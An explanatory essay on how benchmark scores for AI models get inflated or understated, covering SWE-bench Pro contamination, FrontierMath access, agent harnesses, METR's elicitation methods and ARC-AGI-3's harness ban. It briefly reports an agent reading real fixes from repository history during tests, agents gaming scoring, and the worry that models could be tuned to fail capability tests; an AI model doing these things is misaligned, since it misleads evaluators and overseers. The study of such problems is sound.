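All the open projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that companies would leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble, but nothing technical stops a company from including it. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, although it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

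Comparing public and commercial scores should therefore give some idea of how much a model gains from public code. The public scores below come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. The commercial scores come from Morph, which copied them from Scale in September 2026. All four models used the same type of harness on both sets.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
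| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

The margin of error for each difference is about seven points, so chance could explain Claude's drop but probably not the others. The commercial tasks may also be harder, since nobody matched them to the public ones as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. Harder tasks would lower every model's score, but would not easily explain why GPT-5.4 lost three times as many points as Claude. The held-out set would be a better comparison because Scale built it to mirror the public one, but Scale does not plan to publish scores on it.

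Some of the larger reported gaps between public and commercial scores come from tests run under different conditions. Morph lists GPT-5 at 41.8 percent on the public set and 14.9 percent on the commercial set, a drop of 27 points, but the public run used GPT-5's high reasoning setting and the commercial run used medium. In Scale's own comparison, GPT-5 dropped from 23.1 percent to 14.9 percent, or about eight points.

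Developers report much higher public scores with their own harnesses. The highest in Morph's list is 89.9 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, which does not appear on Scale's leaderboard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best public score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The rise prompted a second audit, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the public tasks broken and engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. In September 2026 Scale released a checked version with 642 public tasks.

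A model can also find the answer during the test. Morph describes a report from March 2026 that the software containers for SWE-bench Pro contained each project's full history, including the real fix. An agent could search the history for a function's name and read the solution. The person who reported this found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 21 of 100 tasks using the mini-swe-agent harness. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not disclosed whether its leaderboard runs used the corrected version. All eight scores in the table come from mini-swe-agent, so the flaw could have raised some of them. Keeping code out of training data does not prevent this, and neither does using a private codebase if its container includes the history.

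### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred advanced mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Most of the problems were not public, but OpenAI had access to them. When OpenAI announced o3 that December, it reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know at the time that OpenAI had paid for them.

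Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the funding, but did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems or who could see them.

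Critics objected strongly, as the headline *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) indicates. Part of the criticism concerned the contributors, and Epoch AI admitted that its contract had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

The other part concerned o3's score. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems, and that OpenAI employees had publicly called the set "strongly held out". Neither statement includes evidence that outsiders could check. An agreement not to train on the problems also does not rule out other uses, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores.

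Epoch AI's reply described the holdout set as "unseen-by-OpenAI" and as a means of independent verification, but *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the set did not exist yet. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as adding that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The score had therefore not been independently verified in January 2025.

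Withholding solutions keeps a developer from training on them, but a company that has the problem statements can still hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or train a model on the areas of mathematics the problems cover. The holdout set is also small, with only 50 problems. Suppose a model solves 25 percent of problems whose solutions it hasn't seen, and access to solutions raises its score on the other 250 to 35 percent. Chance can shift the difference between the two scores by about 13 points in either direction, so a comparison would probably miss the ten-point inflation. The two groups must also have the same mix of difficulty, which is hard to arrange when the problems range from school olympiad level to near research level.

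### How researchers detect contamination, and what they miss

Benchmark designers can mark their files with a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings and passwords on posted datasets. Neither would have protected SWE-bench, because the fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. The string is also lost when someone copies a problem into a blog post without it. Developers often also search for text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this can miss a paraphrase or a translation.

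Researchers can also give a model the start of a problem and check whether it completes the rest, as Chen and colleagues did, or measure the probability it assigns to the text, as Zhang and colleagues did. These methods detect exposure, which does not always raise a score. Exposure to GSM8K problems did not help Llemma, while Math-Shepherd apparently gained without it. Completion can also mislead, because a model may work out a fix from the hint instead of recalling it, as GPT-5.2 could have done, or may fail to recite a solution that still helps it on the benchmark.

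A test with a date cut-off includes only problems that appeared after the model's release, so the model cannot have trained on their published solutions. Some coding benchmarks continually add new GitHub tasks for this purpose. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 17 percent of the 110 newer tasks that Chen and colleagues used as a control. The gap could come from contamination or from the newer tasks being harder. Each batch of new tasks is small, and testing each new model requires a newer batch. Even with a date cut-off, a test can include a new bug in an old project that the model has trained on.

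A fresh parallel test like GSM1k directly measures how much a score is inflated, but it is expensive, and its result depends on how well the designers match the original test's difficulty. Like ARC's semi-private set, it also becomes less reliable once researchers send the problems to commercial models. Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked this way, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

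As with ARC's puzzles, fresh problems of the same kind cannot reveal that a developer practised for that kind of problem. Three coding models might each score 80 percent on a public benchmark. The first has memorized many of the fixes, the second was trained on thousands of similar tasks from other projects, and the third was trained on ordinary code and never on tasks in this format. The first should score lower on new tasks in the same format, since its memorized fixes no longer help. The second and third may still tie, so a reader would not know that the second might do much worse on programming work that looks different.

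Developers commonly give their models this kind of practice, and often say so. Deng and colleagues mention that developers can use SWE-bench-style tasks for training as well as testing. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its training tasks share no projects with SWE-bench Pro. Keeping the projects separate guards against leaked answers, but the model may still have had more practice than its rivals at fixing bugs in this format. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much practice a model has had, so some researchers have proposed giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

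## Web and software agents, where developers may build tools but not see the test tasks

Fixing a bug in a large project takes many steps, so researchers usually test coding models as agents, inside a harness that lets them search files, edit code and run tests. Other agents browse websites or shop online. Developers can write knowledge of the test tasks into such harnesses, and *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) calls this a much more serious problem than contamination of training data. Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, and a lookup table could in principle score 100 percent on many of these benchmarks.

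### How different the held-out tasks should be

Held-out tasks are the usual remedy, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks should depend on what the benchmark's designers want to claim. The more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those its developers worked with. The researchers sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set.

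| Level | What the benchmark measures | What its designers should hold out | Benchmarks that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as school arithmetic | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may change its layout | Examples that differ in kind from the training examples | 3 of 6 |
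| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks complied, even though the researchers also counted a stated intention to create a suitable held-out set as compliance. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one, though the designers of two of these planned to add new tasks. The exact count involves some guesswork, because many designers had not said how general an agent they had in mind.

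AlfWorld, a test of household tasks in a simulated home, has a held-out set that doesn't prevent handcrafting. The hidden tasks take place in new rooms but belong to the same six types as the training tasks, so a developer could write a routine for each type. Mind2Web, the only domain-general benchmark that met the holdout requirement, holds out two whole categories of website.

The four levels resemble Chollet's degrees of generalization, turned into instructions for benchmark designers. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers, rather than agent developers, responsible for preventing shortcuts because removing shortcuts from one benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent tested on it.

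### An agent built for WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and an online shop. When Kapoor and colleagues examined its leaderboard, an agent called STeP was first with 35.8 percent, more than double the score of the best agent WebArena's designers had tested and over ten points ahead of the next entry. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures, called policies, for the specific tasks in WebArena.

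Several tasks, for instance, require the agent to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit. A person new to the site would look for a link to the profile and click on it. STeP's policy takes the site's address and adds "/user/" and the username. How well this policy would do on held-out tasks depends on how they differ from the known ones:

- If the tasks only involve other users of the same site, the policy works every time, so a held-out set of this kind would not reveal it.
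- If the site starts to use "/member/" in its addresses, the policy leads to a page that does not exist.
- If the task is to book a train on a new site, STeP has no policy for it and must rely on the general ability of its model.

An agent may also call such policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks add up. If each of 24 calls had an independent 2 percent chance of failing after a redesign, all 24 would succeed only 62 percent of the time.

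WebArena had no held-out set, so its leaderboard could not separate these cases. Kapoor and colleagues expect that STeP would do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, but they did not test this. They also found errors in STeP's reported score, which left out eight tasks and counted some failed tasks as solved.

STeP's developers wanted to build reusable policies for tasks known in advance, and their design makes sense for that purpose. But the score misleads someone who uses the leaderboard to choose an agent for other websites.

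### Agent benchmarks since 2024

Designers have since improved how they score agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examines 17 benchmarks and provides a checklist. Under its checklist, an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, which rules out shortcuts. The benchmark should also record a success only if the agent completed the task, which rules out scoring errors like the ones in STeP's records.

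*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies this checklist to agents that try to improve on published machine-learning methods. After pilot runs exposed shortcuts, the researchers put the test data out of the agent's reach, had a second agent compute the score with standard code, and had a third check the record of each run for signs of gaming. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, lists leakage audits and step-by-step inspection of runs among the field's responses to weak benchmarks. These measures make it harder for an agent to cheat during a test, but most do not stop a developer from building a harness for the test beforehand.

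Progress on the graded rule is less evident. SWE-Bench Pro's held-out set, for example, was built to mirror its public one. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the original SWE-bench inadequate because its held-out projects were too much like the others, and suggested holding out projects in other programming languages.

Terminal-Bench, another widely used test, has 89 tasks. In *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, Vaughan (2026) warns that a harness tuned to those tasks may do worse on a task from a programmer's own project. He reports scores of 81.8 percent for a harness called ForgeCode and 77.3 percent for OpenAI's Codex, a difference of about four tasks.

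### Why capability tests require preparation

Some evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and for them a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Many leading AI companies have committed to basing their safeguards partly on such tests. If a model fails a test only because its harness was poor, the company may release it with too little protection, and a determined user with a better harness may then get it to do the dangerous task. Evaluators therefore use prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do, a practice they call elicitation.

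In a set of guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons for active elicitation. First, someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has published, can modify it to make it more capable. Second, even if nobody can modify the model, its users will try many prompts and tools, and evaluators cannot easily predict how much these might improve its performance. Third, the company that made the model might have adjusted it to fail the evaluators' particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

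No evaluator can try everything that all future users will try. The guidelines therefore aim to estimate what a moderate effort could achieve, without requiring evaluators to make the whole effort themselves. Evaluators give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, put it in the best harness available, and sort its remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
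|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would remove it on nearly any task | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it wherever it appears, even on the test tasks |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to remove it on the development tasks, then count any that remain on the test tasks |
| Trade-off: a fix that helps on this task may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget | Either fix it on the test tasks too, or make a reasonable attempt on the development tasks and count what remains |

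If a browsing tool misreads one website and the fix would be extra code for that site, METR classes the problem as a trade-off rather than an ordinary bug. Such code would be much like STeP's policy for Reddit profiles, and could make the agent look better at general browsing than it is.

Evaluators must judge which failures are spurious, and this gives them some power over the result. METR recommends that an outside party read the records of the test runs to confirm that the evaluators followed the procedure. It also warns evaluators not to lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. On a public leaderboard, people would worry that evaluators were using those choices to raise the score. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

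### Development tasks and test tasks

In a companion protocol from METR (2024), evaluators adjust an agent's prompts, tools and training on a development set, for which METR suggests the public part of its task collection. They then score the agent on a test set from the part that is not public. To judge whether they have adjusted the agent enough, they ask whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve its performance on the test tasks.

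An agent that does much better on the development set than on the test set may be overfitted. When this happens, METR advises evaluators to try a version fitted less closely to the development set, because the fitting may have made the agent worse at new tasks.

METR (2024) tested how much elicitation adds, using 195 tasks that had played no part in building its agents. In a simple harness, GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and 30 percent after OpenAI's further training. METR then added more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38 percent, though the gain could be due to chance.

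The experiment suggests that a model's general training can matter much more than the harness. But METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, and that model's low score makes the gain from OpenAI's training look larger. METR also tried a limited range of techniques and could not modify the model freely, so a better-equipped team might have gained more from elicitation.

### Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

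METR's best-known results use a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time, where length means the time that skilled people need. It does not refer to how long the agent itself works. The researchers collected 170 tasks, from picking out a file type in a few seconds to software projects of many hours, and timed people on most of them. For each agent they then fitted the curve

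$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is its time horizon. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so p is 50 percent when t equals h. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is two hours and its 80 percent horizon is five times shorter, it would complete 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of ten-hour tasks.

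According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators use a small development set to choose a harness for each new model and to fix spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. They look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and check that its token budget was large enough.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so on Kapoor and colleagues' scale this split supports a claim about one domain at most. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most paid work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks.

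METR widened its range of tasks in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Sayash Kapoor, lead author of *AI Agents That Matter*, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

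### Simple and elaborate harnesses

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI during 2025 came from two commercial coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR leaves them out of its measure. But METR (2026) had compared both with its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before each step.

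METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in two others, Codex and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

One explanation is that companies design these products for programmers who check in as the work proceeds, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. The comparison also slightly favoured METR's harnesses, because preliminary results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while the reverse was true for GPT-5. METR acknowledged that its setup for the commercial products was still rough. Opus's horizon in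 Claude Code barely changed when METR allowed it four times as many tokens, so a shortage of tokens probably does not explain the result.

Other comparisons of general-purpose harnesses have reached similar conclusions. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that, with the same model, coding harnesses differed by at most eight percentage points in the share of tasks solved, and that chance could explain all but the largest difference. But some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

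Kapoor and colleagues had found a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They called GPT-4 up to five times, with more randomness on later attempts, until its code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. This method was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much. Developers who had not tried simple retries could easily have attributed gains from extra attempts to their agent's design.

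Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares specialized and generic harnesses on five public agent benchmarks and finds that the specialized one scored higher in 34 of 36 pairs. Many of the specialized harnesses were built for the benchmark they were tested on, whereas METR compared harnesses that nobody had built for its tasks. The two findings are compatible if a harness helps most when its developers know what kind of task it will face. The 36 pairs are an imperfect test of this, because Synopticon Research also counts Claude Code, a general coding product, as specialized.

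### Different mistakes, different rules

Leaderboard organizers need rules against inflated scores because entrants want to score high, whereas the rules for a capability test have to prevent understated scores because the company that made the model may want a low one. METR tells evaluators to use whichever version of the model and harness performs best. Picking the best performer can let luck inflate the score, as it can on a leaderboard, but METR accepts some of that risk because it wants to estimate what the model could do when skilled people use it.

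The two kinds of test also treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a company must be 95 percent confident that its model is below a capability threshold, but the range of likely scores includes that threshold. Under METR's protocol, evaluators either repeat the tasks until the whole range is below the threshold or treat the model as above it. On a leaderboard, an agent gets no credit for an ability it only might have.

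STeP's kind of engineering is harder to classify. A buyer can learn little from it about how an agent will do on unfamiliar websites, but someone with a single harmful aim would have strong reason to write procedures for that aim. A test on unseen tasks can therefore understate what such a person could achieve. To account for this, METR adds a safety margin to the measured score and has evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

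Letting evaluators write solutions to the test tasks would not solve this problem, because the score would then measure the evaluators' ability. It could also lead a company to adopt costly safeguards against an ability its model lacks. METR and Kapoor and colleagues therefore agree on the main point, that developers may prepare an agent as thoroughly as they like as long as they don't use the test tasks to do so. METR makes one exception, for repairs to spurious failures and some trade-offs on the test tasks, because these are meant to remove obstacles rather than supply answers.

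When developers may build tools but not see the test tasks, the score reflects both the model and its harness. ARC Prize wanted ARC-AGI-3 to measure what a model can do without a developer's help, so it also barred purpose-built harnesses.

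## ARC-AGI-3 and the ban on purpose-built harnesses

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles of earlier versions with short video games. The games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, takes one action and sees what changes. Each game draws its actions from the same short list: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

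In a public game code-named ls20, the player takes a symbol across a map to a matching object and has to transform the symbol on the way, as ARC Prize explained after a trial contest in 2025. In another, vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach set heights. New players know none of this and have to press keys to find out what each one does, guess what counts as winning, and test the guess. The first level of each game is a tutorial that a player may win by luck (random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries), and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

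ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games, and the designers could not use letters, numbers, recognizable objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of novelty. Two games were probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the prize contest. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones about ten to one. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are only meant to show people the format. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics with little overlap. ARC Prize intended this as a defence against mass practice on generated tasks, which it suspected had happened with the earlier puzzles.

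### Scoring by the number of actions

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by how many actions they took and uses the upper median as the baseline. With four or five finishers, that is the third best. If the baseline is h actions and an AI agent takes a actions, the agent's score for the level is

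$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that matches the baseline gets 100 percent, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions. (As printed, the formula would let a very fast agent reach 132 percent on a level, but the paper's text caps a level at 115 percent, as does *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games.)

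Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An agent's score for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it finished. Here is an invented example:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
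| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 30 | not finished | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | 40 | not reached | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |

The agent finished three of the five levels but scored only 22.8 percent. The overall result is the average over all games.

At launch, the best models scored under 1 percent on the semi-private games, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and Grok 4.20 at 0.10. ARC Prize contrasted these scores with 100 percent for humans. In a forum post, the user momom2 called that contrast "basically p-hacking" because ARC Prize kept only games that some people could finish, set the baseline from the people who succeeded, and penalized anything slower.

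The criticism of the human figure is fair, because the figure means that each game was finished by at least two people, and an ordinary person would score well below 100. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only six of twelve solved tr87. Harsh scoring does not explain the models' results, though. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so an agent that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score 4 percent. Models that scored 0.5 percent or less finished very few levels beyond the tutorials.

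### What ARC Prize counts as preparation

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. It therefore tries to leave out gains that come from preparing for the benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* divides these into two kinds:

- Task-specific overfitting occurs when developers who know the public games build a system and then score it on those same games. They may have trained it on the games or merely configured its harness with the games in mind. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human play.
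- Domain-specific overfitting occurs when developers prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. They may train it on many synthetic lookalikes or write strategies for such games into its harness. Even a hand-picked choice of tools can count.

ARC Prize guards against the first kind by keeping scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. It guards against the second by testing only models that companies offer through a general-purpose API and by giving every model the same five-sentence prompt. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest tells the model to reply with an action and explains that the game will execute the last action in the reply and that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

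The models get no tools, although ARC Prize admits that a company could be running its own tools behind the API. It compares the procedure to testing a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. METR, by contrast, looks for the best harness for each new model.

Harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores. ARC Prize warned against reading those scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, but it expects companies to build the best general ideas into their models, as OpenAI did when it turned chain-of-thought prompting into the reasoning model o1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* now requires entries to be "general purpose and reproducible", which in principle rules out the most specialized ones.

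### The experiment with Duke University

ARC Prize supports the ban with an experiment from before the launch. It sponsored a small team at Duke University to build a harness and gave them only three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). Frames of 64 by 64 cells quickly fill a model's context window, so the team let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves and their results. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people need.

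ARC Prize then tested the same model with and without the harness on the full public set, most of which the team had not seen. In a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent alone and 97.1 percent with the harness. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent both with and without the harness.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that models can read the grids and use the interface well enough, since one model came close to a perfect score through the same interface when given the right harness. The TR87 result supports this, at least for games like TR87. The paper also concludes that scores obtained with harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because harnesses' success on games the developers have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

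The pair of games does not support that second conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the team's three games, although The Decoder reported that the harness succeeded on a "known environment" and failed on an unfamiliar one. That contrast would have been good evidence if it were accurate. In fact, the harness scored 97.1 percent on a game that its builders had never seen and that half of the human testers failed to solve. The results show that the harness carried over to one new game and not the other. They cover only two of the 25 games, and the paper does not report the rest or say how many times the model played each game.

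Later results from the same team suggest that much of the harness's benefit did carry over to other games. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports a score of 42.4 percent for Opus 4.6 with a further version of the harness. Perfect scores on the three original games would account for only 12 of those points, so the other 22 games must have averaged at least 34 percent. The team could study all 25 games by then, so this is not a clean test on unseen games. But the harness's improvements came mainly from giving the model its complete record of play, rather than knowledge of particular games. A standard coding agent without that record scored 18 points less. Further additions, such as tools for taking notes, made little difference.

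The Duke experiment shows that a harness can move a model's score on a game across almost the whole scale. If every company used its own harness, readers could not tell from the leaderboard which model was better. That is a good reason to test all models through one common interface, but the experiment provides little evidence that harnesses work only on the games their developers know.

### Would hidden games make the ban unnecessary?

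Some people thought ARC Prize's hidden games were already a better remedy than a ban. In the Hacker News discussion *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user falcor84 argued that a harness that overfits should lose points on those games. On this view, ARC Prize should let developers build what they like, because a harness full of tricks for ls20 would fail on games its developers had never seen.

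A harness can overfit to the domain even when it is tested on hidden games. The hidden games have new mechanics, but they share the same grid, colours, list of actions, easy first level and scoring formula. A developer can therefore write advice that suits all 135 games: try each action once on the first level, save every frame, write a program that predicts the next one, and plan the shortest route before moving. That advice would raise scores on the hidden games, although the developer supplied it and it may not improve the model's performance on other kinds of work.

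It is hard to say where such advice stops being special preparation. Keeping records and testing hypotheses are sensible in any unfamiliar situation, and commercial coding agents routinely give programmers file storage and code execution. Another user in the same discussion, krackers, called the restriction arbitrary because tool use always needs a harness and the paper never defines which ones are valid. ARC Prize later gave a different reason for leaving out such tools, arguing that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a score achieved with those tools reflects the model and its tools together. This argument is about fair comparison with people, so it would apply even to tools not designed for ARC.

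### Harnesses on the public games

A harness built by the company Symbolica scored 36.08 percent on the public games on the day ARC-AGI-3 launched (Symbolica, 2026). Using Opus 4.6, it finished 113 of 182 levels and seven complete games for $1,005. A coordinating agent delegates all play to other agents, which send back short summaries. This keeps the coordinator's record small enough for it to plan over a whole game.

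Symbolica said that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts (in the longer copy of lairv's thread, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*). A former Symbolica developer answered that the company's toolkit was general and that any harness has to describe the tools for its task. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Chollet was talking about the prompts and the developer was talking about the underlying software.

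Under ARC Prize's definitions, the prompts are enough to disqualify the result, but they do not show that it was overfitted to particular games. Symbolica had worked on the three preview games, but by the same arithmetic as for the Duke team, it must have averaged at least 27 percent on the other 22, which had only just been released.

Within months, other developers reported nearly perfect scores on the public games. The table gives a selection, but it is not a ranking of harnesses because the systems ran on different models.

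| System | What it adds to a model | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, adapted by ARC Prize | A general agent with memory and code execution | 5.2% |
| Continual Harness | Software that rewrites its own prompt and skills | 20.5% |
| Symbolica's harness | A coordinator and several playing agents | 36.1% |
| Schema | Rules written as a program and tested before planning | 99.0% |
| AVO (NVIDIA) | Lasting memory and a supervisor | 100% |
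| Tycho | A program that models the game, with attempts to disprove it | 100% |

Continual Harness tries to avoid handcrafting by having the model improve its own harness. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that the system started with no hand-made tools or specialized software in earlier tests on Pokémon games. Schema's score has a different weakness, which is that it combines results from two models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they ran one model on every game, reran the games that scored below 80 with another model, and kept the better result for each.

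AVO is the most interesting case for the ban because NVIDIA first built it for something else. AVO is a coding agent that spent seven days speeding up software for graphics processors, testing more than 500 ideas. It keeps a memory of earlier work, and a supervisor redirects it when it stops making progress. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and changed the tools and scoring around it. With Claude Opus 5, it finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 actions, while *VISTA*'s harness had needed 7,542 with the same model.

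ARC Prize would accept a public score of 100 as verified only if the system also scored at least 85 on the semi-private games. NVIDIA points out that its result covers only the public games. It also warns against treating the gap between its result and Opus 5's official score of about 30 percent as AVO's contribution, because the reasoning settings and the whole test set-up differed. NVIDIA says less about another difference, which is that its engineers took parts of the game interface from *VISTA*, whose developers had tested their design on the same 25 games. AVO therefore shows that an agent made for one kind of work can do another once people who know the format have connected it to the new task, but ARC Prize's definition would still count the agent as prepared.

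Much simpler software has scored nearly as high. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, scored 99.95 percent by writing the current board to one text file and the history to another, and letting Opus 5 search them with ordinary tools. The model matters at least as much as the harness here. *PRO-LONG* reached 42.4 percent with Opus 4.6 and 97.4 percent with the newer Fable 5, although the second score is from the better of two runs and was achieved with a higher limit on actions.

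None of these scores shows how well a system would perform on hidden games, and some developers say so. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that has no game-specific code but that its author developed mostly on the game ls20, and it states that only the private games can show how well the approach generalizes. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, gives an example of how little a public score can mean. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model than GPT-5.6, scored 96.42 after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written for the games.

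### Purpose-built entries on hidden games

The prize contest provides the missing test, because it allows any harness and scores it on hidden games. In the 2025 trial, which had three hidden games, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs in Zurich won with a score of 12.58 percent. It used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions. The runner-up built a map of the game states it had seen and scored 6.71 percent. Both mostly searched for a winning sequence of actions by chance.

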